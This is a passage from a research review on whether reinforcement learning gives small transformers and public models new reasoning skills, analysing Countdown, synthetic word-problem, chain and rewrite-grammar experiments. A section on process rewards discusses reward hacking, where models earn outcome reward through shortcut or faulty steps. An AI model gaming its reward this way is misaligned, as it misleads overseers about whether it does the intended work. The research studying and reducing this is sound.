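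The search model's result is harder to explain as reweighting. Its training traces all came from one depth-first program, which solved 57% of the puzzles, so the model had no second strategy to switch to. When models only imitated these traces, increasing their size from 3M to 144M parameters did not improve results. If the program also solves 57% of the test puzzles, the RL model must have solved at least about 25 that the program could not. This is stronger evidence than Gandhi and colleagues' 36% that a model departed from the search it was shown.

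The RL model may still differ from the program in a simple way. The program often failed because it discarded the correct branch and stopped early. A model that learned to ignore the discarding rule, or to keep going when the program would have stopped, could beat 57% without any new way of choosing steps. One could test this by counting how often the RL model visits states that the rule would discard.

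Qin and colleagues point to a drop in the Jaccard index, which divides the number of puzzles that both the model and the program solve by the number that at least one of them solves. Higher accuracy alone accounts for part of that drop. If the program solves 114 puzzles and the model solves all of those plus 26 more, the index is only 0.81.

Training on better demonstrations produced some of the same improvement without RL. When Qin and colleagues trained a model on traces that skipped one intermediate step, it solved 124 of the 200 puzzles. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) varied the number of backtracks in the synthetic traces used to train a public Qwen model before RL, and found that the best number depended on the difficulty of the task.

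### More search or better search

Qin and colleagues scored the search model on single traces, not repeated samples, so the pass@k test cannot be applied to its gain. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) did sample repeatedly in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*. They pretrained 228M-parameter models from random weights on 500,000 Countdown traces. GRPO raised the accuracy of their ordinary search model from 57.3% to 60.0%, which is still below the 68.4% of puzzles that the model had solved in at least one of eight attempts before GRPO.

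Their main model could also split a search into parallel threads, each of which explored one branch and returned a result only if it succeeded. GRPO raised the model's accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%. The average number of threads rose from 6.1 to 8.2, and total tokens rose by about half.

During pretraining, the model had learned to follow an instruction setting the number of threads. When it was told to use ten threads, it scored 83.2% before GRPO and 83.3% after. RL had taught the model to search more, and almost none of the gain came from choosing better steps. Qin and colleagues' result cannot have quite the same explanation, because their model improved even when the length of the search was fixed.

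None of these studies breaks down accuracy by the structure of the solution. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) did this for public Qwen2.5 models in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They removed from the RL data every puzzle whose solution has the form A/B + C, or a four-number extension of it. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely wrote them for the puzzles they solve, even with many samples. It learned to use them correctly through GRPO on the remaining puzzles. This looks like composition, but Qwen's pretraining data may well have contained similar problems.

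Their method would be useful for models trained from scratch, because the usual way of generating Countdown puzzles heavily favours easy structures. A random generator can produce a sum of four numbers in 120 equivalent ways but A/(B − C/D) in only one. It also discards results outside a fixed range, which makes multiplication and division about a tenth as likely to appear as addition and subtraction. A gain of several points in overall accuracy could therefore come almost entirely from puzzles solved by adding and subtracting.

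## Synthetic word problems graded by number of operations

Zhang and colleagues grade their arithmetic word problems by the number of operations, whereas the Countdown studies mostly report one overall accuracy. They pretrained small transformers on problems with two to ten operations, varied the difficulty of the problems used for RL, and tested the models on problems with up to twenty operations. RL helped the models solve longer problems than any in pretraining, but how much it helped depended heavily on the difficulty of the RL problems.

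### How the generator builds a problem

The generator is based on GSM-Infinite, a synthetic benchmark modelled on GSM8K. According to *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), which also uses GSM-Infinite, the benchmark's problems are realistic enough that training on them can improve a model's reasoning on other tasks.

The program creates the graph, with an arrow for each dependency between two quantities, and assigns the arithmetic operations and starting numbers. It then turns the graph into a word problem using a story template about zoo animals, schools or a film festival. The same graph can produce a zoo problem and a school problem that require the same calculation.

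One of the paper's school problems begins roughly like this. Westhaven has 3 high schools, 2 medical schools and as many elementary schools as high schools. Evervale has twice as many medical schools as Westhaven has schools of all kinds. How many medical schools does Evervale have? The solution defines one quantity at a time:

```
High schools in Westhaven = 3
Elementary schools in Westhaven = 3
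Medical schools in Westhaven = 2
All schools in Westhaven = 3 + 3 + 2 = 8
Medical schools in Evervale = 2 × 8 = 16
```

The total is the sum of the three kinds of school, but the question omits this. Each template leaves some dependencies unstated, and the model has to learn them from examples. The generator can also produce a problem in reverse. Suppose Evervale has 22 schools in total, 16 of them medical, and two more elementary schools than high schools. If x is the number of high schools, then x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, so x = 2.

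Zhang and colleagues define the number of operations as the number of arrows in the graph. The Westhaven problem has five: one for the elementary schools, three for the total and one for the doubling. A person would probably count only three operations, two additions and a multiplication, so a "ten-operation" problem is somewhat easier than it sounds.

### Training and scoring

The 100M-parameter models have a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens. In the main experiment, pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with worked solutions, divided equally among the three templates. Half of this data was problems with eight to ten operations, 30% was problems with five to seven, and the rest was problems with two to four. RL then used GRPO on about 200,000 problems, with six rollouts per problem and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

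The test program parses each solution and accepts it only if the final answer is correct and every quantity in the original graph appears with the right value and dependencies. Extra steps are allowed, but a single missing step makes the solution wrong. All the pass@k scores (the share of problems with at least one success in k samples) use this standard.

Strict scoring matters because answers to word problems are often small whole numbers, which a model can guess in 128 attempts. But strict scoring also rejects any valid method that skips one of the expected quantities. The test can therefore show that a model carries out the known procedure on longer problems, but not that it has found a new one.

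### Practising just beyond the pretraining range

Zhang and colleagues ran RL on four ranges of difficulty, starting from the same base model each time. They tested each resulting model on problems within the pretraining range, slightly harder problems with 11 to 14 operations, and much harder ones with 15 to 20. The base model solved some of the slightly harder problems within 128 attempts, but almost none of the much harder ones.

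On problems with two to ten operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, regardless of the data used for RL. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as RL sharpening abilities the model already had. That is plausible, but the flat pass@128 is only limited evidence for it, because the base model's pass@128 was already close to 100% and had almost no room to rise.

RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems beyond the pretraining range. The gains extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither pretraining nor RL had included. During RL, the reward rose clearly for models trained on 9 to 12 or 11 to 14 operations, but levelled off for those trained on the easiest range or the hardest, 17 to 20. The paper's text gives the easiest range as 7 to 10 operations, while its table of data gives 8 to 10.

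GRPO's scoring explains much of this pattern. A group of rollouts provides a reward signal only if some are right and some are wrong, so most of the computation spent on very easy or very hard problems is wasted. With six rollouts, a model that is right half the time produces a mixed group 97% of the time. At an accuracy of 1% or 99%, only about 6% of groups are mixed, and at one in 10,000, about 0.06% are.

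Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's "edge of competence". They advise choosing RL problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves within k attempts, and repeating the selection as the model improves. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* reaches the compatible conclusion that more data keeps helping RL unless the tasks are too hard for the model to learn from.

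The position of this edge depends on pretraining. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the RL problems at 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of pretraining data near the top of the two-to-ten range. Increasing this share consistently improved the final models, but the gain from RL was largest at an intermediate share. With 20% of the pretraining data near the top of the range, RL raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. A large gain from RL can therefore mean that pretraining left easy improvements unmade, and it doesn't imply a better final model.

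Zhang and colleagues think the edge of competence explains why studies of larger models conflict. Studies that find no gain at large k mostly use mathematics and code, which pretraining covers well, while those that find large gains use tasks that were rare in pretraining. This explanation fits their results, but it remains a hypothesis for public models because their pretraining data are unknown.

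### Whether a longer chain is a new ability

This result goes further than the parity experiment, where pretraining included complete worked solutions of the same length as the test problems. Here no pretraining solution had more than ten operations, so RL cannot have selected a style of answer to fifteen-operation problems that the model had already seen in pretraining.

However, the pretraining data already contained the method. The models had seen millions of examples of finding a quantity whose inputs are known, calculating it and moving on to the next. Solving a fifteen-operation problem means repeating these steps more times. Whether RL can combine steps when the pretraining data doesn't contain examples of how to chain them is a harder question, and it can't be tested with a puzzle that has only one way of chaining steps.

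A gradual improvement in reliability could produce the whole result. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 62% of the time, independently of the others. It gets about one full solution in 14,000 right, and its pass@128 is about 1%. If RL raises the accuracy of each step to 80%, the model gets just over 1% of full solutions right, and pass@128 rises to 77%. The model has learned no new operation or method, yet it would previously have missed most of the problems it now solves in 128 samples.

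The real base model did well at ten operations, so it must have been more accurate per step on short problems than on long ones. The extra errors on long problems may have come from having more quantities to keep track of. RL on slightly longer problems seems to have reduced those errors on even longer problems too.

Zhang and colleagues' probability measurements fit this account. They calculated how much RL reduced the negative log-likelihood of correct solutions, which is higher when the model assigns them lower probability. The reduction shrank smoothly as the test problems got further in length from those used in RL. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations also gave the largest reduction on problems with 15 to 20. This looks more like one skill becoming reliable over a wider range than like a new skill suddenly appearing. A more direct test would plot the accuracy of each step by its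 position in the solution, before and after RL, and the existing parser could do this.

"New ability" is a reasonable description if it means that users can now get answers to problems the model almost never solved before, but misleading if it suggests that the model invented a way of reasoning. The difference still matters a lot in practice for predicting a finished model's behaviour, because someone who sampled the base model 128 times on the longest problems would have concluded that it could not solve them.

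### How much pretraining a new story needs

The next experiment put familiar arithmetic in a different story setting. Pretraining included zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, but any school problems had only two. Zhang and colleagues set the share of school problems at 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the pretraining data. RL then used equal numbers of zoo and school problems for each number of operations from 2 to 20, with no worked solutions.

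At 0% and 0.1%, RL failed to teach the models to solve longer school problems. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and the gain in pass@128 reached about 60 points. The base models could already solve long zoo problems, so RL had to extend that ability to school problems they had been trained on only in their simplest form.

If the shares refer to tokens, 1% is still 100 million tokens of two-operation school problems. The experiment cannot show whether success depends on the percentage or the absolute amount. It also does not locate a threshold precisely, because Zhang and colleagues tested nothing between 0.1% and 1%.

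The kind of example also matters. In another experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of pretraining but covered the full range of 2 to 20 operations. After RL, the model solved many school problems, even when RL used only zoo problems. The same share of two-operation examples had not been enough. The 1% figure applies only to this particular gap between simple and complex problems.

The failure at 0% may also reflect unfamiliar vocabulary more than weak reasoning. A model that had never read a school problem would not have been trained on words that appear only in those problems, and could not have learned unstated rules such as which kinds of school make up a city's total. A large language model trained on ordinary text is rarely given a story whose words are all new to it, so the result probably applies best to specialised notation or obscure fields.

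Zhang and colleagues also varied the mix of zoo and school problems used in RL, while holding pretraining at 99% zoo problems and 1% two-operation school problems. RL with no school problems, or only 1%, produced little transfer. At 10%, or about 20,000 problems, pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points, and larger shares added little. RL on school problems alone did not reduce performance on zoo problems.

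Zhang and colleagues compared the graphs of correct school solutions with those of zoo problems to see whether the models were copying or creating. Solutions with up to ten operations were similar to the zoo graphs, while longer ones had more unfamiliar structures. The researchers take these as evidence of new reasoning patterns. But strict scoring accepts a solution only if it contains the question's own graph, so the question largely determines the structure of any correct solution. Longer questions have more possible structures, and a correct solution to an unusual question will have an unusual structure whether or not the model reasons in a new way.

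### Mid-training with the same computation

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and RL, in which the model continues next-token prediction on a narrower set of data. Zhang and colleagues tested whether mid-training is a better use of computation than more RL. Their mid-training data was mainly worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations, the range that had worked best for RL.

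They expressed the cost of RL in tokens of ordinary training. Training a model with P parameters takes about 6P arithmetic operations per token. For each token, GRPO needs about 2P to write it, 2P for the reference model in the KL penalty and 6P for the update, which makes 10P. An RL token therefore costs 10/6, or 5/3, as much as an ordinary one, and the cost of a run is

(5/3) × number of problems × 6 rollouts × 2,048 tokens per rollout.

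For 200 RL steps with 1,024 problems each, this comes to about 4.2 billion tokens. The researchers then divided several budgets between mid-training and RL. RL received 20% of the budget in the "light RL" setting and 80% in the "heavy RL" setting, and mid-training received the rest.

The headline result is that mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 percentage points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The best division depended on the test and the budget:

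| Total budget | Best pass@1, 11–14 operations | Best pass@1, 15–20 operations | Best pass@128, 15–20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 billion tokens | Light RL | Heavy RL | Heavy RL |
| 8.4 billion tokens or more | Light RL | Heavy RL | RL alone |

Mid-training helped most with reliably solving problems similar to those in its training data. For much longer problems, it was better to use most of the compute budget for RL, and with enough compute, RL alone solved the widest range. Mid-training therefore had an advantage in pass@128 on the hardest problems only when the budget was small.

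The comparison equalized computation but not information. Mid-training supplied complete solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations, whereas RL had to find such solutions by sampling. This difference hardly matters when a program can generate solutions for free, but for real mathematics, writing the demonstrations could cost far more than the computation. The formula also counts every rollout as 2,048 tokens, the maximum length, so it overstates the computation used by RL if most solutions are shorter.

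The paper also describes the budgets inconsistently. The main text equates 1 billion tokens of mid-training with 100 RL steps, but under the formula 100 steps are equivalent to about 2.1 billion tokens. The detailed table of runs equates 1.05 billion tokens with 50 steps, so the main text probably contains an error. If the main text is correct about the runs, RL alone used about twice as much computation as mid-training alone.

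### Paying for correct steps

Because an outcome reward ignores the reasoning, training can strengthen faulty steps that happen to end in the right answer. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Zhang and colleagues used their parser to add a process reward, equal to the share of required steps that the model got right. The combined reward is

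R = α × outcome reward + (1 − α) × process reward.

They also tried a stricter version that gives the outcome reward only if every step is correct. For a problem with ten required steps and α = 0.2, the rewards for three kinds of answer are as follows.

| Answer | Outcome reward | Combined reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps and the answer correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer correct, no valid steps | 1 | 0.20 | 0 |
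| First nine steps correct, answer wrong | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

Under the combined reward, a solution with mostly correct steps but a wrong final answer scores higher than a correct answer reached by guessing. The combined reward can also provide a training signal when all six rollouts give the wrong answer, because some will usually contain more correct steps than others. The strict reward removes the incentive to guess but makes successes rarer.

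Zhang and colleagues found that using process rewards in RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@1 by 4 to 5% on problems with 15 to 20 operations and reduced structural errors. Among the combined rewards, α = 0.2 gave the best balance. The strict reward also produced substantial gains.

*Reproduction logbook*, an audit of the paper, disputes part of this finding. It comes from a challenge, described in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, in which coding agents try to reproduce the claims of papers at a machine learning conference. The audit trained no models but checked the paper's figures and released files. It accepted five of the paper's claims, including those about the edge of competence and 1% exposure. For process rewards, it cites a released table of results on the hardest problems. In that table, the rate of shortcuts fell from 46% under the outcome reward to 38%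 and 25% under two process-aware rewards, but pass@128 also fell, from 42.8% to 3.1% and 0.7%.

These figures and the paper's cannot both describe the same models on the same problems. Pass@1 cannot exceed pass@128, so a model with a pass@128 of 3.1% cannot have gained 4 points in pass@1. The table may come from different runs, or one of the sources may contain an error. The logbook is unreviewed work by an AI agent, so it does not overturn the result, but the claim that process rewards improve accuracy needs an independent run. Both sources support the narrower claim that process rewards reduce reward hacking, which Zhang and colleagues retain in the abstract of their conference version.

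Process rewards are also unusually easy to provide here, because the correct graph for each generated problem is known. In ordinary mathematics, a person or another model has to judge the steps, and the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recommend process rewards only where the supervision is high-quality.

### A theorem about easy examples

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, argue for keeping easy problems in the mixture, whereas the edge-of-competence advice implies discarding problems that the model already solves reliably. They analyse a simpler task mathematically and then test the idea with Zhang and colleagues' generator.

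The input is a shuffled list of links that form two separate chains of n points each, along with a starting point. The model must output the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. It may output other points first, and its answer ends when it outputs the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 for the correct endpoint and 0 for the other, so choosing an endpoint at random succeeds half the time.

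No fixed-depth transformer can always solve this task in one step when the chains are long, assuming a widely believed conjecture about the limits of simple circuits. The task is easy to solve by following the links one by one. A path that often goes backwards can also earn nearly full reward if it stays on the right chain, so the reward alone does not favour the direct route.

The analysis covers a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. It assumes that pretraining has left the model slightly more likely to step forwards than backwards, with some chance of jumping to the other chain. RL follows the exact policy gradient. Difficulty is the number of steps from start to end.

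Under Theorem 2, RL succeeds if a fixed share c of the training examples start within a constant number of steps of the end. For any permitted error ε, the training time needed to make every step go forwards with probability at least 1 − ε grows no faster than n²/(cε²). The model then follows chains of any length from any starting point, including harder ones than it trained on. The proof requires the remaining examples to start far from the end, with none of intermediate difficulty, but Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition is unnecessary, and RL succeeds without it in their experiments.

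Theorem 3 covers training data without easy examples. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes during training for a time that grows exponentially with n.

This is because a jump leaves the model equally likely to finish at either endpoint, which removes the connection between good steps and reward. Suppose the model steps forwards 80% of the time, jumps otherwise, and never steps backwards. From k steps away, it reaches the right end without jumping with probability 0.8^k. If it jumps, it succeeds half the time, so its overall accuracy is (1 + 0.8^k)/2.

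At two steps from the end, accuracy is 82%, and raising the probability of a forward step by one percentage point raises accuracy by about 0.8 points. At 30 steps, accuracy is 50.1%, and the same improvement adds only about 0.02 points. At 100 steps, it adds roughly a hundred-millionth of a point. The model still receives reward on about half of its attempts at long examples, because half of its guesses are right, but taking better steps barely changes that reward. Easy examples provide a usable gradient, and the improvement carries over to long chains because the same weights control every step.

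In experiments without most of the theorem's simplifications, a one-layer transformer was trained on chains of 12 points, always starting within four steps of the end. It then solved every test example by the direct route, including those that needed 11 steps.

### Do easy examples and the edge of competence agree?

Ran-Milo and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' pretraining recipe and changed only the mixture of problems in RL. They tested each model after 200 GRPO steps on problems with exactly 20 operations.

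| Operations in RL problems | Pass@128 at 20 operations |
|---|---|
| 20 only | 43.2% |
| 17, 18, 19 and 20 | 48.2% |
| 10, 13, 17 and 20 | 80.2% |
| 10 to 17 | 78.7% |
| 10 to 20 | 84.8% |

Training only on the target problems gave the worst result. A mixture of problems with at most 17 operations did far better, although none were as long as the test problems. Variety alone does not explain the difference, because the two mixtures with four lengths each gave different results despite having the same share of 20-operation problems.

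This scoring is less strict than Zhang and colleagues' because it counts a problem as solved if any of 128 final answers is correct, even if the reasoning is wrong. If all problems were equally hard, a model could score 43% by answering correctly about once in 227 samples, and 85% by answering correctly about once in 68. Guessing could account for much of the 43%, and even a score of 85% would not mean that the model was reliable.

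A second experiment is less open to this doubt. Ran-Milo and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a public model, on systems of equations whose variables are all 0 or 1, and tested it with a single greedy answer per problem. Training only on the longest chains of dependencies gave 52.9% accuracy, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A mixture of all lengths gave 96.2%, and a mixture limited to shorter chains gave 91.6%. A Llama model of similar size showed the same pattern. The pretraining data for both models are unknown, but unfamiliar data cannot explain why the same starting model succeeds with one set of RL problems and fails with another.

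The theorem and the edge-of-competence advice are closer than they sound. The "simple" word problems in these mixtures start at ten operations, the top of the pretraining range, and include the 11 to 14 operations that Zhang and colleagues recommend. Both groups also found that practice at 17 to 20 operations worked poorly. In the theorem, the base model is far from perfect even on easy examples, meaning those with few steps, so these examples are at its edge of competence. Zhang and colleagues instead define difficulty by how often the current model succeeds.

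The theorem allows every training example to be easy, and easy examples were enough in the chain task. But in the arithmetic experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues found that very simple problems alone did not prepare a model for the hardest ones. Zhang and colleagues' easiest RL range likewise produced little improvement in the reward. One possible reason short problems cannot teach everything is that longer word problems have more quantities to keep track of, whereas following a link in the chain task is the same operation at every distance from the end.

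A broad mixture does not require new problems to be selected as the model improves, as training at the edge does. Longer problems already in the mixture become useful when the model starts to produce both right and wrong answers to them. However, many rollouts go to problems that are currently too easy or too hard. Neither group compared a fixed mixture with repeated selection at equal computation, so their results do not show which approach is more efficient.

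## A rewrite grammar in which every step can be checked

After RL, Zhang and colleagues' models solved longer word problems by repeating kinds of step they had seen many times in pretraining. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) designed a task where repeating known steps would exceed the model's length limit before it reached a full solution. After RL, a small transformer solved some of these problems by merging several known steps into one. The pretraining data contained no merged steps, and a program could check each one the model wrote. This is some of the best evidence from a model trained from scratch that RL can assemble a procedure, although the comparison with the base model is weaker than it first appears.

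### Expanding and contracting words

The grammar has 20 letters, from a to t. Each letter has one to three replacement strings, each two to six letters long, and no string belongs to more than one letter. An expansion replaces a letter with one of its strings, and a contraction turns a string back into its letter. The paper's sample grammar has 38 replacement rules, including s → bb, q → imr, j → gd and b → sqjg.

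To make a problem, a program starts with a single letter and expands it repeatedly. The model receives the resulting word and has to contract it back to the original letter. For example, b can expand into bbimrgdg, which four contractions undo:

```
bbimrgdg → bbqgdg    (imr becomes q)
bbqgdg   → bbqjg     (gd becomes j)
bbqjg    → sqjg      (bb becomes s)
sqjg     → b         (sqjg becomes b)
```

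Each string identifies only one letter, but the model still has to choose between overlapping strings. In ndl, it can turn nd into q or dl into n, and either choice rules out the other.

The model writes each step as the word before the change, the position and rule, and the word after the change. Each step therefore contains nearly the same word twice, and the model may write at most 256 tokens. At the easiest level, the shortest solution made of single contractions fits within this limit. At the next level it is one step too long, and it exceeds the limit by one more step at each level after that. A model can solve the harder levels only by doing more than one contraction in a single step.

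Because the rules are known, a program can sort these steps into types. The paper illustrates these types with a smaller grammar that contains b → dff, c → ae and a → bc.

| Type of step | Example | Equivalent contractions |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | dff → b | One rule |
| Macro | bae → a | ae becomes c, then bc becomes a |
| Parallel | dffae → bc | dff becomes b, and separately ae becomes c |

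A merged step is a macro if one contraction uses the result of another, and parallel if the contractions are independent. Any other merged step is spurious, meaning that the grammar doesn't allow it. With these three rules, dae → a would be spurious, because dae contracts only to dc, which no rule can contract further.

In the longer example, the macro bbqjg → b would merge the last two steps, and the parallel step imrgd → qj would merge the first two. Either one would shorten the solution from four steps to three.

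### Pretraining without a goal

The pretraining data consist of random chains of 5 to 50 steps. A program starts with a random word of 2 to 12 letters, lists every valid expansion and contraction, picks one at random, and repeats this with the new word. A 12-layer transformer with roughly 40 million parameters learned to make valid moves from these chains. Because the program picks moves without a goal, the data did not teach the model to prefer moves that lead to a single letter.

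For RL, Abdulsalam and colleagues used GRPO with four rollouts per problem. The mixture was 60% problems from the easiest level and 20% from each of the next two. The reward was 1 if the steps had the right format, each step began with the word that ended the previous one, and the last letter was correct. It did not depend on whether the steps followed the grammar, so a model could earn full reward with a spurious step that happened to end at the right letter.

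The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the model saw the target letter along with the word. If it did, it could have used an easy trick of contracting for a while and then jumping straight to the target. If the earlier steps were correct, the jump would count as a valid macro, because the word does derive from that letter. A model that relied on this trick should have succeeded quickly at every level and made many spurious jumps after wrong turns. The RL model instead improved late on the hard levels and made few spurious steps. Parallel steps are further evidence against the trick, because they leave more than one letter and so cannot be jumps to the target.

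### From single contractions to macros

With 1,024 samples per problem, the base model solved 17.5% of the test problems and none at the two hardest levels. After RL, the model solved some problems at both levels with 16 samples per problem, even though these levels were harder than anything in the RL mixture.

Early in RL, successful solutions consisted mainly of primitive contractions. This phase looks like ordinary amplification. The base model had learned to both expand and contract words, and reaching a single letter requires a long run of contractions, so RL could make rapid progress just by making contractions more likely.

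Macros started to become more common around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered primitive contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel steps appeared later and then became steadily more common. Most of the improvement at the hard levels also came late, as one would expect if the model first had to learn to merge steps.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tracked individual macro rules, such as bae → a, to see whether the model kept using the same ones. The number of newly discovered rules peaked around iteration 10,000. By the end of training, most of the macros the model wrote had already appeared at an earlier checkpoint.

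Some increase in reuse is inevitable because the number of short macros is limited. In the sample grammar, merging two contractions gives about 200. The comparison with RFT is more informative, since the RFT model also discovered macros, but discovered fewer and reused them less. However, 200 macros are few enough to memorise, and each is a fixed string, so these results can't show whether the model learned a general way of merging steps or a list of rewrites that had earned reward.

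RFT used the same problems, number of rollouts and KL penalty, but trained only on the successful answers. It improved early and then levelled off. The RFT model's output was varied, with plenty of merged steps, but a large share of those steps remained spurious throughout training. Under GRPO, spurious steps stayed rare while valid macros and parallel steps became more common.

### How GRPO can suppress a spurious step

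Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this difference by what the two methods do with failed answers. Suppose the model writes G answers to a problem and n of them succeed. Some feature, such as a particular spurious step, occurs in k₁ of the successes and k₀ of the failures. With rewards of 0 and 1, each success has an advantage of √((G − n)/n) and each failure has one of −√(n/(G − n)). The advantages of all the answers that contain the feature add up to

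k₁√((G − n)/n) − k₀√(n/(G − n)) = √(n(G − n)) × [k₁/n − k₀/(G − n)].

The square root on the right is positive whenever the group contains both successes and failures, so the sign depends on the bracket, which is the feature's share among successes minus its share among failures. GRPO therefore makes a feature more likely if it is more common among successes than among failures, and less likely if the reverse is true. This approximation leaves out the KL penalty, the limits on large updates and the way one token's update affects others.

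*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the same structure for the whole update, which is proportional to the average gradient over successes minus the average gradient over failures. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes GRPO as a contrast between right and wrong answers, with weights that depend on the success rate.

Suppose four of eight answers succeed, and a spurious step occurs in three of the successes and all four failures. Each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the total for the step is 3 − 4 = −1, and GRPO suppresses it. RFT keeps only the four successes, three of which contain the step, so the model trains on it.

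But RFT could also make the step less common. The step occurred in seven of the eight original answers (87.5%) but in only 75% of the answers that RFT kept, so a model that reproduced the kept answers would use it less often than before. Filtering lowers a feature's share exactly when the feature is less common among successes than among failures, which is also the condition under which GRPO suppresses it. The paper makes the related point that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, RFT's updates point in the same direction as the policy gradient.

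The two methods can still differ when the model samples few answers. Suppose a spurious step that the model writes only once in a thousand answers appears in one of four successes and two of four failures. RFT trains only on the successes, so it makes the step more likely. GRPO also counts the failures, so it makes the step less likely. Because there are many possible spurious steps, RFT may often reinforce one by accident. These accidents would tend to cancel out with enough samples and small enough updates, but a real run has limits on both.

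RFT also learns from groups in which every answer is correct, while GRPO learns only from groups with both correct and wrong answers. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that when a public Qwen model was trained on GSM8K, 69% of groups of four answers were all correct or all wrong. They also prove that differences in difficulty between problems make such groups more common than expected from the average accuracy.

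RFT might therefore level off because it keeps copying whatever appears in answers to problems that the model already solves. Another result from Nie and colleagues counts against this explanation. They replaced the group comparison with a fixed score of +1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one, which also reinforces groups containing only successes. Accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for a standard group-based method. Learning from failures may therefore matter more than comparing answers within a group, though their task was very different and they measured accuracy, not spurious steps. Running RFT on the grammar using only groups with both right and wrong answers would help tell these explanations apart.

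### Seeing contractions in a row

Pretraining strongly affected whether macros appeared at all. When the pretraining program chose its next move, it multiplied the weight of every available contraction by ρ, which was 4 in the main experiments. If a word allowed three expansions and one contraction, the chance of a contraction was 1/4 with ρ = 1 and 4/7 with ρ = 4. A higher ρ gave the model more contractions to learn from and more runs of several contractions.

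With low ρ, RL never reliably produced macros or parallel steps. With higher ρ, both appeared earlier and in larger numbers. To find out whether this was due to the total number of contractions or to runs of consecutive contractions, Abdulsalam and colleagues generated another dataset with about the same share of contractions as the ρ = 2 data, but in which a contraction was much less likely to follow another. RL on a model trained on this dataset went about as poorly as with ρ = 1.

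Frequent practice with single contractions was therefore not enough, which makes sense given how the pretraining text is laid out. When the text contracts bbqjg to sqjg and then sqjg to b, both ends of the macro bbqjg → b appear close together, and the model only has to leave out the line between them. If an expansion usually separates one contraction from the next, the text contains far fewer examples of the result of two contractions in a row.

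The comparison dataset may also have differed in the lengths of its words or how far they were reduced, because the program first chose between expanding and contracting and then picked a move of that kind. Runs of contractions are the most likely explanation, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate them, and it matched the contraction rate at only one value of ρ. Qu similarly found that models that performed every operation reliably could still fail to improve under RL if they never sampled a complete solution.

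The ablation also shows that macros are new only in a limited sense. No macro appears as a step in the pretraining data, but RL succeeded only when those data often spelled out the same transformation over consecutive lines. The models here needed prior exposure to these short sequences of steps, much as Zhang and colleagues' models needed some prior exposure to a story setting before RL could extend their reasoning to it.

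### How far beyond the base model?

Abdulsalam and colleagues argue that RL built solutions that were not practically present in the base model. The base model's score of zero on the hardest levels is less decisive evidence for this than it seems, because pretraining never gave the model the goal of reaching a single letter, and the 256-token limit ruled out solutions that applied one contraction at a time. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved some of the same problems that way. The result therefore concerns finding shorter procedures and is little evidence of whether the base model could reduce those words at all. RFT is in some ways a fairer comparison with RL than the base model is, because it received the same goal and reward.

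The number of samples also limits how low a success rate can be inferred from zero successes. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) gives the standard calculation. After n attempts without a success, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For one problem with 1,024 attempts, this is about 0.29%, or one success in 340 attempts. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives a more cautious bound that covers several items at once. It would allow up to about 0.56% for any of the 16 problems at a level.

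The average success rate over a level can be bounded more tightly, since 16 problems with 1,024 attempts each make 16,384 attempts. Zero successes imply that the average rate on those problems is below about 0.018%, or one in 5,500, but not that it is zero.

The bound also applies only to the 16 problems tested. Suppose 10% of all the problems at that level are easier than the rest, and the base model solves those in 5% of its attempts. Its average success rate would then be at least 0.5%. But a random set of 16 problems would contain none of the easier ones about 19% of the time, and the test could then easily record no successes.

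A solution can be too rare to appear in this test and still be common enough for RL to find and amplify, because an RL run draws far more samples. The paper does not give the number of problems per iteration, but even with one problem and four rollouts per iteration, the model would have written 20,000 answers by iteration 5,000, when macros began to increase. With 64 problems per iteration, it would have written 1.28 million, including 512,000 for problems that require a merged step. At a success rate of one in 5,500, about 90 of those 512,000 would succeed, which is more than enough to provide a learning signal.

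On the other hand, the sampling settings may have made some solutions unreachable at first. During RL, the model drew each token from its five most likely choices. Any solution that needed a token outside the top five had zero probability under this sampling, even though the model assigned it a small positive probability. RL could reach such a solution only if training on other answers first moved that token into the top five.

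RL could learn macros on easier problems, so it did not need to find complete solutions to the hardest ones. Suppose the base model writes a valid macro 1% of the time when it needs one. It would solve a problem that needs one macro about once in a hundred attempts, and a problem that needs four about once in a hundred million. If practice on one-macro problems raised the rate to 80%, the model would solve four-macro problems about 41% of the time.

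These invented numbers illustrate how the result could be both amplification and composition. The base model might already be able to produce each macro, but would almost never produce a solution that uses four in sequence. RFT also discovered macros, using only answers that its own model had sampled, so it is plausible that some were available early on.

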